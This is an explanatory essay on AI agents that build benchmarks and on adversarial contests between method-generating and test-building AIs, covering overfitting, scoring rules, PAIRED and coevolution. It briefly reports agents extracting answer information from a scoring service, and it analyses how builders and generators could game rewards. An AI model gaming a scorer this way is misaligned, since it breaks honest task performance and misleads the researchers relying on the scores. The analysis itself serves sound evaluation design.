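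The three clear exceptions in that group all had unusual tests. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had only 90 public test examples, and the third had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. A test of 200 questions written by a language model on seven topics could have the same problem as that third competition, since its questions would be far from independent.

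Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test often does little damage because researchers may be following the Ladder without knowing it. They are in effect doing so if they use the test only to see whether their latest method clearly beats the previous best.

### Do agents that submit thousands of methods overfit more?

Method-proposing AIs need not use up a benchmark by testing on it repeatedly, if they search the way people do. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. Each agent tried up to several hundred versions and saw each version's score on the same reused test. Scores on a separate hidden test stayed close to these scores throughout. The agents did just as well when told only whether a version had beaten the previous best.

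The researchers' explanation is that good methods can be described briefly. They had a language model compress each improved method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but had never seen the test. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score for 38 of 41 methods. A prompt that short can't carry much information about the particular test questions, so the gain must have come mostly from the method.

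The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them the test examples themselves, told them to maximise the score at all costs, and in several tasks made the test smaller or added wrong labels. For 38 of the 102 methods, the score on the reused test was more than 10% better than on the hidden one. Fresh agents working from a 128-token description of each method could not reproduce any of those 38 scores, or the scores of 6 of the 64 methods that had not overfitted. A benchmark builder could use this to check for overfitting with little compute, although it would reject some sound methods that are too complicated to describe briefly.

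This reassurance only partly applies to large searches. The reused tests had at least 5,000 examples, and the main experiment encouraged the agents to try a range of approaches without pushing them to win. When Anthropic's agents competed for the highest score in April, some extracted information about the answers from the scoring service, much as Blum and Hardt's attack does.

The number of submissions alone is less of a worry. In the example with 200 questions, the luckiest of 150 useless methods gave about 34 false answers, and the luckiest of 10,000 would give about 28. A few hundred submissions designed to reveal the answers would do more damage than thousands of ordinary attempts.

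### When to retire a test

An adversarial split avoids much of the problem with reuse, because the method generator has had no scores on the builder's new questions to learn from. But any hidden random sample the organisers keep to measure the size of gains will still become less reliable with reuse, and so will the anchor if builders are repeatedly scored against it.

Benchmark builders can benefit from luck too. Suppose the new recipe really cuts false answers from 250 to 200 per 1,000 questions, and the two recipes share 120 of their mistakes. On a test of 200 questions, the new recipe gives ten fewer false answers on average. But a builder that drafts 150 such tests and submits only the one least favourable to the new recipe can expect a test on which that recipe gives about seven more false answers than the old one. The organisers could prevent this by having the builder hand over its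 procedure for writing questions, then using that procedure to draw a fresh set for the final comparison.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the design of a reused test include the conditions for retiring it. A test is saturated, and due for retirement, when the smallest gain worth claiming is within the margin of error. To control reuse, the organisers can limit the number of scores they will report, with the limit depending on the size of the test. If two recipes give different results on a fifth of the questions, then by Sun and colleagues' formula, reliably detecting a true gain of 5 points at the 150th submission takes roughly 2,300 questions, or about 4,800 if the system has already accepted three changes.

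A benchmark needs a retirement rule even if its questions are kept secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. A retired test can still be useful as development data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and converting the old one to this use after each round.

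### Comparing versions, and paying for them

Replacing a benchmark with a new version makes old scores hard to interpret. When Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, trying to copy the original procedure exactly, the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. A research team that tested its old method on the old pictures and its new method on the new ones could have mistaken a real improvement for a large loss.

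The safest solution is to run the baseline and the new method on the same version and report the difference. Organisers can also keep a set of frozen methods, from weak to strong, and run them all on every version. On ImageNet the relation between the two versions was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test should therefore score about 69% on the new one. This conversion works only if both versions rank the methods in nearly the same order. Adversarial tests often change the order, as Phang and colleagues found when they filtered questions against different models.

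Recht and colleagues describe a better arrangement, though they could not find it in place for either benchmark. The makers would collect far more questions than they need, divide them at random and keep some of the sets hidden for years. The sets would be equally hard, apart from random variation, and the organisers would only have to do the setup once. But the sets would all share the same artifacts and would saturate together.

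Harder questions cost more to produce. In the Epoch AI debate, the host said some current benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build. Adamczewski replied that the value of knowing what AI can do is rising too, and guessed, with little confidence, that AI roughly doubled the speed of building MirrorCode. Burnham said the slowest part of building Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems was thinking of suitable ones, and that AI wasn't very good at this.

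Burnham advises releasing a few hard questions first to see whether models can already answer them, before spending months on the rest. An AI benchmark builder could run that check in minutes. It could also make replacing used-up benchmarks much cheaper, if its own tests aren't nearly saturated from the start.

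## How well AIs build benchmarks

AI agents can now build a complete, working benchmark without help, but one that a Meta agent built this way was almost saturated from the start. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building it, scored 98.0 out of 100. When a person gave the same agent detailed instructions, it built much harder benchmarks.

### What a builder has to deliver

Suppose an AI has to build a benchmark to test the claim that a new training recipe cuts false answers by 20%. It must first state the ability it will measure, which researchers call the *construct*. Here, that might be answering factual questions in English truthfully without refusing more often. The AI then needs tasks that require this ability, a grading method that distinguishes false answers from refusals, and a reference solution for each task.

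A benchmark also needs evidence that its scores measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, models already known to be more truthful should score higher on a truthfulness benchmark. Benchmarks made by people often lack this evidence too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread problems of this kind, even in popular hand-built ones.

### Benchmark design as a search

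Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, treated benchmark design as an optimisation problem. Their system searches over short descriptions of possible datasets, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", in repeated rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4, proposes five descriptions after seeing how accurately a test model answered questions on earlier ones.
2. A filter drops unimportant topics. For factual subjects, a topic counts as important if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
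3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions and answers for each description, using help that the test model doesn't get, such as Wikipedia articles or a mathematics program.
4. The test model answers the questions, and its accuracy goes into the record for the next round.

After eight rounds, the system gives each description a score:

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those the system predicts from their results on older benchmarks. The weights β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10 keep the three terms at a similar size. The system writes a larger dataset from the description with the highest J.

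The extra help in the third step lets GPT-4 write questions that it might get wrong without that help, while keeping the answer key accurate. Crowd workers found errors in about 5% of the questions, which is at the upper end of the usual range for human-made datasets. A run cost about $15. The best model got 44% of the new history questions wrong, compared with 10% on existing history tests. The new questions were also harder in economics, science and maths, but in the published results the multilingual ones were much easier than the human-made set.

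A benchmark's questions can fail to measure the stated ability even when the answer key is correct. For example, the system chose the description "Probability of two dependent events" for one dataset, but a question in it asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails, which are independent events.

Rewarding novelty is also risky in an adversarial split, because it favours topics on which normally strong models do badly. Gemini Pro usually ranked about sixth on economics questions but came 16th on Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. That is a real gap in Gemini's knowledge, but its result on one topic picked from a search over about 40 is weak evidence of how well it knows economics in general.

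### Do the best answerers write the best questions?

A model that is good at answering questions is not necessarily good at writing them. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and a panel of ten models answer them. The correlation between models' ranks as answerers and as benchmark designers was only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The estimate is rough because it covers few models, mostly small and cheap ones from 2025.

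The designers wrote 16,669 questions, and automatic checks removed about 11% of them for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. GPT-5 mini's remaining questions also had the highest *discrimination*, meaning that models that did well on the other questions were more likely to get each one right. Across the six designers, those with a larger share of questions removed tended to have lower discrimination (a correlation of −0.62). This may be because ambiguous questions mislead strong and weak models alike, but with six designers the correlation could easily be chance.

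Two people checked a sample of 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5. More often, the questions were too easy. On the English computer-science set, the panel averaged between 85% and 91% accuracy, whichever model had written the questions.

### How much direction a builder needs

Meta's AutoBenchmark experiment is the most direct test of what a benchmark-building AI can do alone. Li and colleagues had agents build benchmarks for research agents, in a study that also introduced HackBench. Each run has ten rounds, and each version of the benchmark has ten tasks.

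In every round, an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first creates or revises the tasks. It writes the instructions, the software environment, the grading criteria and the reference solutions, and decides what evidence the solver will see. Before any solver starts, the system runs the reference solutions through the real grader. If they score below 0.9, the agent must repair the tasks.

Muse Spark 1.1 itself and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, then try to solve the tasks, with up to 24 hours for each task. A low score should mean the benchmark is hard, but a broken grader or an impossible task would also lower it.

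AI judges review the benchmark on five criteria: construct validity (whether it measures the ability it claims to measure), correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. The next revision starts from the hardest version so far that passed all five.

The builder could still make tasks that are hard only for the two solvers whose results it sees. To detect this, the researchers also ran two outside solvers and hid their results from the builder. Nvidia's Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only the version finally chosen.

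The researchers compared four levels of human direction:

- **None.** The agent gets general rules and chooses its own subject.
- **One sentence.** A person says what the benchmark should target.
- **A detailed brief.** A person writes a full specification and selects the source material.
- **A detailed brief and later advice.** A person also looks at the results during the run and tells the agent what to do next.

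The middle two levels were tried on two benchmarks. In Rebuttal Bench, an AI judges whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection. In Graveyard Bench, an agent proposes a research idea and loses marks if scientists have already tried it and given up. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark and direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
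| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed brief | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed brief | 52 | 84.4 |

The detailed brief made both benchmarks harder for both outside solvers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each score is an average over ten tasks. Opus 5's drop from 90.7 to 84.4 on Graveyard Bench is less than full marks on one task. Nemotron's drop on Rebuttal Bench equals full marks on about four tasks, which is much more convincing. The brief also came with selected sources, so it isn't clear how much the instructions helped on their own.

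The 98.0 comes from a single autonomous run in which the agent also picked the subject. Another run might have produced a harder benchmark, and the subject may explain part of the difference from the other benchmarks.

The fourth level of direction helped a stalled run produce a harder benchmark. In the third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, agents fix bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions: make the job last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on that branch's best version and 88.1 on the other's. The instructions didn't cover what to measure and would all suit many other benchmarks, so organisers could try giving them to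 every builder from the start.

The AI judges found faults that did not show in the scores. In one version, supposedly neutral evidence files contained the answers, so solvers got nearly everything right, just as they would on an easy test. In another, a source listed as a book chapter was a university home page. The judges also rejected the version of Rebuttal Bench with the lowest score up to that point, because it failed on feasibility. The run went back to an earlier version and later produced a harder one that passed every check. However, Muse Spark was both builder and judge, so a pass from it is weaker evidence than a specific fault that anyone can confirm.

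### Setting the difficulty

Agents also struggle to make a task moderately hard. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents an existing task and records of a model attempting it. Each agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that would test the weaknesses those records showed. The tasks were meant for training models, but building a benchmark takes much the same skill.

A new task counted only if the model solved it in one to four of six attempts. Just 15% to 25% of the tasks met that condition, although the agents could run the model themselves while they worked. Tasks that met it and had no disqualifying defect usually tested the right weaknesses. After a further deduction for weaknesses the tasks missed, no agent scored above 20 out of 100.

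DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most tasks at the right difficulty of any agent, twelve, but the lowest score. Seven of the twelve failed the check for defects, largely because they were too close to the original tasks, and a close copy can easily match the original's difficulty.

The strongest agent scored substantially higher with four times as much time, but the cost of each usable task hardly changed. A builder can therefore get enough good tasks by writing many and discarding most of them, if someone funds the extra work.

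*AutoSciBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result for AI builders. In all three fields tested, two AI judges gave generated science tasks higher average quality scores than tasks selected by people. But the judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written the generated tasks. They judged from the questions and data files, while AutoDataBench's agents did poorly on a condition that depends on running the task.

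### Can an AI-built test rank models correctly?

A benchmark should rank better systems above worse ones. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI designers each build a test of coding, office work and reasoning, meant to reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks at much lower cost. Each designer had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trial runs. It could reuse existing questions or write new ones, but the test needed at least 100 questions.

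The researchers ran the finished tests on 13 models. The designers had been able to try their questions on only four of these, and had seen scores from only six of the 14 target benchmarks. The main measure of ranking was *pairwise agreement*:

PA = (C + ½T) / N

N is the number of pairs of models with different scores on the target benchmark. Of these pairs, the new test puts C in the same order as the target and ties T. Twelve models with different scores form 66 pairs. A test that orders 48 of them correctly, ties 3 and reverses 15 has an agreement of (48 + 3/2)/66, or 75%. A test that gives every model the same score gets 50%.

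The two best tests, by Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, each reached about 75% on average. The highest possible figure was 91%, because the target benchmarks sometimes disagree about which of two models is better. The best tests therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between a test that scores every model the same and that maximum.

A much simpler baseline test did nearly as well as most of the designers' tests. People chose 16 public sources of questions and decided how many to take from each, and a program then drew 120 questions at random. The baseline reached 68%. On the same 12 models, four of the eight designers with complete results beat it, but only Grok and Kimi did so by more than a point. In coding, the baseline beat every designer. People had used their knowledge to choose the sources, and three hours of work by an agent often added little.

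Doing well on the visible benchmarks also did not reliably predict doing well on the hidden ones. Grok had the highest pairwise agreement on the visible benchmarks, but Kimi had the highest on the hidden ones. On a second measure, which also compares the size of the scores, Claude Fable 5.1 led on the visible benchmarks and Grok led on the hidden ones. Each designer made only one test, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

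Grok's test shows a clear sign of fitting the visible results too closely. Grok searched for question weights that would reproduce the known order and score gaps of a few models, and it ended up putting 94% of the weight on six of its 20 office-work questions. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all the questions equally, the pairwise agreement stayed at 76% on the 12 models, and the second measure rose from 22 to 37 out of 100.

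Other faults came from how the tests ran. GPT-6 Astra's spreadsheet tasks helped rank the models, but in 46 of 96 attempts the model reached its output limit without giving a final answer, so the tasks may have measured brevity as much as spreadsheet skill. One of DeepSeek's questions asked for a letter count and then supplied the exact text to output.

The designers repaired some faults themselves. Astra noticed that a grader was marking an answer down for leaving out a statistic the question didn't require, and it corrected the question. Running Grok's test on the models cost only about $9, compared with $109 for Fable 5.1's.

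When one AI proposes methods and another builds benchmarks to challenge them, agreement with established benchmarks is only a minimum requirement for a new benchmark. The method-proposing AI has probably already done well on the established ones, and the benchmark builder's job is to find where their results are misleading.

### A critic that never runs out of faults

*AlphaLab*, a system from Morgan Stanley, has a Builder, a Critic and a Tester prepare the evaluation before research begins. The Critic sends the Builder's code back if it finds a serious fault, and the Tester starts only after the Critic approves the code.

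In one case, the research task was to forecast traffic at 862 road sensors for the next 24 hours. The Critic found two faults in the Builder's code. Under some settings, the past data given to a forecasting method could include the hours it was supposed to predict, and one error measure used a weekly cycle where the standard version uses a daily one. The Builder fixed both faults, the Critic approved the new version, and it passed all 23 of the Tester's checks. The process took about 40 minutes.

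*AlphaLab* found that the exchange may not end on its own, because a model told to look for faults will keep finding them. Agents resolved all the substantial problems within five to ten rounds, and the remaining complaints were about style or other minor matters, so *AlphaLab* limited the number of rounds.

A contest between AIs can't wait for the critic to run out of objections either. A limit on rounds works, but it could cut off a serious objection that comes late. Requiring the critic to demonstrate each objection might be better, for example by showing a forecast that improves because it uses the leaked hours. The critic could still complain about style, but those complaints wouldn't delay the test.

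It is hard to tell how much the Critic improves the evaluations, because *AlphaLab* measures the effect of removing other parts of the system but not this one. The system was also given its error measure from the start, so the Critic was mostly checking whether the code calculated it correctly. Some models can't yet do even that calculation. GPT-5.1 mini ran 33 experiments and never calculated the required score correctly.

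Grading code can also be hard to check because it is too long. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI-written evaluation code was two to three times longer than necessary and scattered over five to seven files.

### Where people are still needed

Another Meta team has come closer to routine use. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from changes the company's programmers have already made. A model gets a description of a change and tries to write the code for it, and an AI grader compares the result with the programmers' version.

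The agent accepts a benchmark only if clearly stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. If a benchmark fails, the agent first changes which tasks it selects. It may not adjust the grader just to get the expected ranking.

The agent built five benchmarks, with people stepping in on three. On the five combined, models that had played no part in building them ranked in the expected order, with GPT-5.5 passing 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passing 60.5%.

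A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its grading is unsound. The team tried a deliberately broken grader that read only each model's account of its own work, not the code. It still put the models in the right order, and the agent's checks caught it only because it passed at least 90% of every model's work.

Expert engineers found other problems when they reviewed 30 tasks. They rated 15 as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor. Five of the grader's 58 verdicts were wrong, and in each case the grader failed a model for omitting details the task never mentioned. The automatic checks can miss this fault because it may lower every model's score by a similar amount.

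Current agents can write the software for a benchmark, produce questions from reliable sources, and repair a fault once someone has found it. With a large enough budget, they can also discard tasks that are too easy or too hard. People still need to decide in detail what a test should measure, choose the source material, and check a sample of the tasks and grades.

An adversarial split would make the first of these jobs easier, because each claim already specifies an ability and the conditions under which the method should work. That is more detail than the one sentence some of Meta's agents received, but less than the detailed brief. People could write one brief and select one set of sources per field, then reuse them for many claims.

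The sample checks have to detect grading mistakes that affect one method more than the other. The invented recipe is claimed to cut false answers by 5 percentage points, from 25% to 20%, but 9% of the verdicts in the engineers' sample were wrong. The comparison might still be valid if such mistakes affected both recipes equally. But a recipe that favours short answers would leave out more details, and a grader that marked down every omission could hide a real improvement.

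## Scoring the two sides, and how the contest can stall

A benchmark builder will optimise for its reward just as a method generator does. If the organisers reward the wrong thing, they will get tests that nobody can pass or that only the builder can pass.

### Three rewards for the builder

The simplest reward is the method's *failure rate*. If a method scores m on a test, where 1 is a perfect score, the builder receives

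1 − m

Organisers could instead reward *separation*, which is a test's power to tell good methods from bad ones. This takes a panel of older methods whose quality people already know. If the good ones average G on the test and the bad ones average B, the builder receives

G − B

A third possibility is *regret*, the gap between the reference solution's score, r, and the method's:

r − m

Suppose a builder has drafted four tests for a model trained with the new recipe. The first asks for facts that no source records, so nobody can answer it. The second is easy. The third asks for obscure facts that a good encyclopedia contains. The fourth asks for the dates of famous events, but its grader accepts only dates written as year, month, day, a format the questions don't specify.

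| Test | Method (m) | Reference (r) | Good panel (G) | Bad panel (B) | Failure rate | Separation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fair but hard | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Secret convention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A builder scored on failure rate does best with either the impossible test or the one with the secret convention. It would submit the fair hard test if scored on separation, and the test with the secret convention if scored on regret.

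The secret convention scores well on regret because the formula counts the reference's perfect score as proof that the method could have done better. But the builder wrote both the grader and the reference solution, so the reference contains information that the method never had. Anyone else working from the questions alone could also score 0. Meta's AutoBenchmark required reference solutions to pass the real grader, which would rule out the impossible test but not the secret convention.

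Organisers can fix most of this by taking r from an independent solver that is given exactly the same information as the method. On the secret-convention test that solver would also score 0, so the builder would gain nothing from that test. The fair hard test would then give the builder the highest score, even if the solver scored only 0.8 on it. But a builder would get no credit for a fair test that no available solver can pass.

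Separation picks the right test in this example without an independent solver, but it can miss what the builder is supposed to find. Suppose the new recipe makes a model refuse harmless questions and none of the panel's methods do. On a test that exposes this flaw, the good and bad panel methods might all score 0.9, so the builder would get no reward for finding it.

### PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced regret as a reward for an AI that designs tasks. In their system, PAIRED, an agent learns to reach a goal among obstacles. A designer places the agent, the goal and the obstacles, and a second agent, allied with the designer, tries the same layout. If U is the reward an agent collects on a layout, then

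regret = U(ally) − U(agent)

The designer and the ally both receive the regret as their reward, and the agent receives minus the regret. A designer rewarded only for the agent's failures could maximize its reward by walling off the goal. When the reward is regret, walling off the goal gives the designer zero, because the agent and the ally both fail.

Scoring by regret also rewards simple failures. Agents score higher when they reach the goal quickly, so the ally scores highest on short routes, and the designer does best with the easiest layout that the agent can't yet solve. This would be an advantage in research, because simple failures are easier for people to check.

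Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a failure-rate designer and none for agents trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other agents never did. Each figure comes from ten trials for each of five random seeds, so the percentages are rough.

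PAIRED's scoring rule would cause trouble in a contest over research claims. To reduce noise, it calculates regret as the *best* of the ally's scores minus the *average* of the agent's. If the two were equally good, each made ten attempts, and scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the regret would still average about 0.15. A builder could therefore earn money from tests whose only fault is that scores vary from run to run. Organisers should instead compare averages over equal numbers of runs.

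The ally also trains alongside the designer, so the two could develop shared conventions. In PAIRED the agent can learn these conventions because it keeps training, but a frozen method can't. The independent solver should therefore not have trained with the builder.

### What to pay the method generator for

The method generator's reward should be its gain over the tuned baseline rather than negative regret. A research claim is about improving on an existing method, and a recipe for small models can be a real advance even if its models still score far below a strong independent solver.

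A fixed payment for every claim that survives would encourage tiny, safe claims. A better rule, borrowed from the usual way of rewarding honest forecasts, is

payment = g² − (g − c)²

Here c is the gain the generator claims and g is the gain the organisers measure on fresh questions, both in percentage points. The generator claims that the invented recipe cuts false answers by 5 points. If the real cut is 3 points, the generator receives 9 − 4 = 5 for claiming 5, the same for claiming 1, and 9 for claiming 3. If the recipe does nothing, the generator loses 25 by claiming 5 and loses nothing by claiming 0. Even with noisy measurements, the average payment is highest when the claim equals the expected gain.

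The generator could game this rule by stating very narrow conditions, such as English questions about rivers. To prevent that, the organisers can measure g on a random sample of all the questions people care about, and use the old recipe's answers wherever the new method's conditions aren't met. A large gain on rivers would then add almost nothing to g. They would also have to include some of the builder's tests in the sample, at a weight fixed in advance, or the generator would lose nothing when the builder found a fault. Side effects that don't change the number of false answers, such as extra refusals, need a separate penalty.

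### Sorting networks and their parasites

The idea of evolving tests against solutions is much older than language models. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used it to search for short *sorting networks*. A sorting network sorts a list through a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known design took 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

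Hillis first ran a control search in which the tests did not evolve. It used a population of 65,536 networks and ran for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation the computer scored the networks on sample lists, kept the better half and bred new networks from them with small random changes. The best network it found needed 65 steps. The search tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Much of the testing was also wasted, because after the first few generations almost every surviving network sorted most of the lists correctly.

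Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for each list the opposing network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and networks without the flaw gained an advantage. The best network from this search needed 61 steps, one more than the human record.

Hillis reports that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but the published comparison covers only the best network from each kind of search. The networks also began with 32 steps that most of the best human designs share, so the computer did not discover the whole design.

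Hillis scored his parasites by failure rate, the same reward that led to impossible tests in the four-test example. It worked here because every list has a correct order that a computer can check, so the parasites could not write a test that was impossible or relied on a hidden convention. A builder of AI benchmarks can do both, so failure rate is a safe reward only after something else has removed the invalid tests.

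### When one side is too far ahead

Even valid tests stop being informative if one side always wins. Suppose the builder writes questions so obscure that models trained with the old and new recipes get every one wrong. A real 5-point gain would not show up in the scores, and neither side would learn which changes helped. The same thing happens if both recipes score 98%.

Researchers call this *disengagement*. Making the tests less aggressive can help. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) found this by evolving sorting networks against tests, called parasites, that scored highest when they beat the networks often but not always. If a parasite beats every network, selection has no differences between the networks to act on.

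*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to train language models to prove theorems. One model sets problems and another attempts each one eight times. The setter's difficulty reward is the share of attempts that fail, but it is zero for problems that no attempt solves and for the easiest 30% of each batch.

This keeps the problems near the limit of the solver's ability, but the contest can still stall. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It therefore solved most problems either every time or never, which left the setter with almost nothing to learn from.

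The same rule would pick the fair, hard test from the four without needing a reference score, but it would also ignore every test that a method fails completely. It would have given a builder no reward for the HANS sentence pairs on which BERT scored 0%. Organisers should reward a builder for a test that a method fails completely if an independent solver passes it.

### When old weaknesses return

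Both sides can also keep winning and losing without making progress. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, by Nolfi and Floreano, explains this with an example in which each side has two strategies and responds to the other's latest one by returning to an older one of its own.

The invented recipe could go through the same cycle:

1. The builder asks about obscure facts, and a recipe that makes the model refuse when unsure does well.
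2. The builder starts counting refusals, and that recipe fails.
3. The generator switches to a recipe that makes the model answer everything, which passes the refusal test.
4. Since no model refuses any more, the builder goes back to obscure facts. The model now invents answers, so the generator brings back refusals.

Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but after four changes nothing has improved.

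Nolfi and Floreano saw this in simulations of two small robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast. They evolved 100 of each for 100 generations and repeated the experiment ten times. Then they tested the best robot of every generation against the best opponents from all generations. On average, later robots did no better than earlier ones. The robots kept losing good strategies and finding them again, even though each had been tested during evolution against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that such cycles are the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments.

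The obvious remedy is to keep old opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed a "hall of fame", which saves good individuals from earlier generations for later contests. In the example, the refusal test would stay in use after models had stopped refusing, so the generator could not bring the old trick back.

A hall of fame takes more computing with every round. If checking a method against each old test takes a half-hour training run, 150 rounds of tests add 75 hours of computing for every new method. In Nolfi and Floreano's robot experiments, a hall of fame reduced the cycling, but in one of them plain coevolution tended to produce better robots.

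The generator receives used tests for development, so the archive should store the builder's procedure for writing each test and use that procedure to write new questions each time.

### A low standard that neither side gains by leaving

The two sides can also settle into a routine. Suppose the builder mostly asks about dates and place names because those answers are easy to check, and the generator tunes its recipes for such questions. The builder still finds a few failures each round, the generator still shows small gains, and both collect steady rewards.

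If the builder tries questions about cause and effect in history, the checkers will reject many of its first attempts and its reward will fall. If the generator develops a recipe that helps with cause and effect, no test will show the improvement. Neither side benefits from changing alone, so the contest stalls even though the two sides have no agreement or shared interest.

Programs that learn a game by playing each other may draw again and again, take turns giving away easy wins, or play only a narrow range of positions. Blair and Pollack call these outcomes collusive equilibria in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* They argue that backgammon programs largely avoided them partly because backgammon has no draws, and partly because the dice keep pushing both players into positions that neither chose.

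Organisers could draw the topic of each test at random from the conditions stated with the claim. The builder would then have to write questions about cause and effect whenever that topic came up. Some rounds would produce weak tests because the builder handles some topics badly.

If several builders compete, another of Rosin and Belew's techniques, *competitive fitness sharing*, would help. It divides the credit for defeating an opponent among all those who defeated it. If ten builders catch the same fault, each gets a tenth of the reward, while a builder that alone finds a fault gets the full reward. Builders therefore have more reason to look beyond dates and place names.

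Backgammon also needed careful scoring. Blair and Pollack's program improved by playing against slightly altered copies of itself and moving a little towards any copy that won. At first a copy had to win three games out of four. Each game between equal players is like a coin toss, so an equally good copy would succeed about 31% of the time. The program improved quickly and then began to get worse. When Blair and Pollack raised the requirement to five games out of six and later seven out of eight, that chance fell to about 11% and then 3.5%, and the program kept improving. By the end it won 40% of its games against a strong public program.

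They also played the games in pairs, using the same dice rolls but reversing the order of play. The equivalent for two training recipes is to test both on the same questions, with the same number of runs.

### Keeping every test that separates two methods

An archive doesn't need every old test. De Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, would keep a test only if it separates some pair of methods. Writing G(a, e) for method a's score on test e, the test separates a from b if

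G(a, e) > G(b, e)

A set of tests is *complete* for a group of methods if it makes every such distinction that any possible test could make. De Jong and Pollack proved that comparing methods on a complete set gives the same result as comparing them directly on all the underlying abilities that matter. One method counts as better only if it does at least as well on every test and strictly better on at least one. A complete set needs at most n² tests for n methods, so 100 tests would be enough for ten methods, no matter how many the builders wrote.

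The proof assumes that a test never shows an improvement where there is none. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption, and so does a secret convention that one method happens to follow. So does noise, because two equally good methods will nearly always get slightly different scores on a 200-question test. Organisers would have to keep only tests on which the difference is larger than chance would produce. Many pairs of methods will also have no winner, because a method counts as better only if it wins or ties on every test.

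De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* uses a small example to show that dropping the wrong test can permanently lose an ability. Suppose one recipe handles obscure facts well but refuses too often, and the organisers discard the obscure-fact test. A recipe that never refuses but invents obscure facts will now look better in every way and replace the first one. De Jong also warns against archives that only keep the winners of each generation, because many methods can fail a test that reveals little about how they differ.

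De Jong's archive guarantees that its methods never lose the ability to pass a set of tests they could once pass. To do this, it discards methods that another method beats outright but keeps every test, and in the experiments the collection of tests kept growing. De Jong also proved that keeping only a fixed number of layers of methods, with the tests that separate them, can't give the same guarantee.

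These experiments used artificial problems in which each "method" was a short list of numbers and most random changes made it worse. On one, two ordinary coevolution algorithms regressed while de Jong's archive made steady progress. An earlier algorithm by de Jong and Pollack accepted a new method only if it beat an existing one outright. It did well when abilities could improve smoothly but stalled when they improved in steps, because it rejected the sideways moves needed to reach the next step. The archive accepted such moves but was slower on the smooth version.

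A large archive may measure only a few abilities. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, a summary of de Jong's work, gives the example of a tiny version of Nim with nine different opponent strategies, where two dimensions were enough to predict how any player would do against all of them. If 300 stored tests could be reduced in the same way, organisers could run a few of them on each new method and save the rest for claims that come close to being accepted.

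*A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) shows how to check whether a scoring rule works. It uses a problem small enough to run every possible test, then measures how closely the scores from coevolution match the scores on all the tests. Organisers could try their payment rules on small tasks like this before relying on them.

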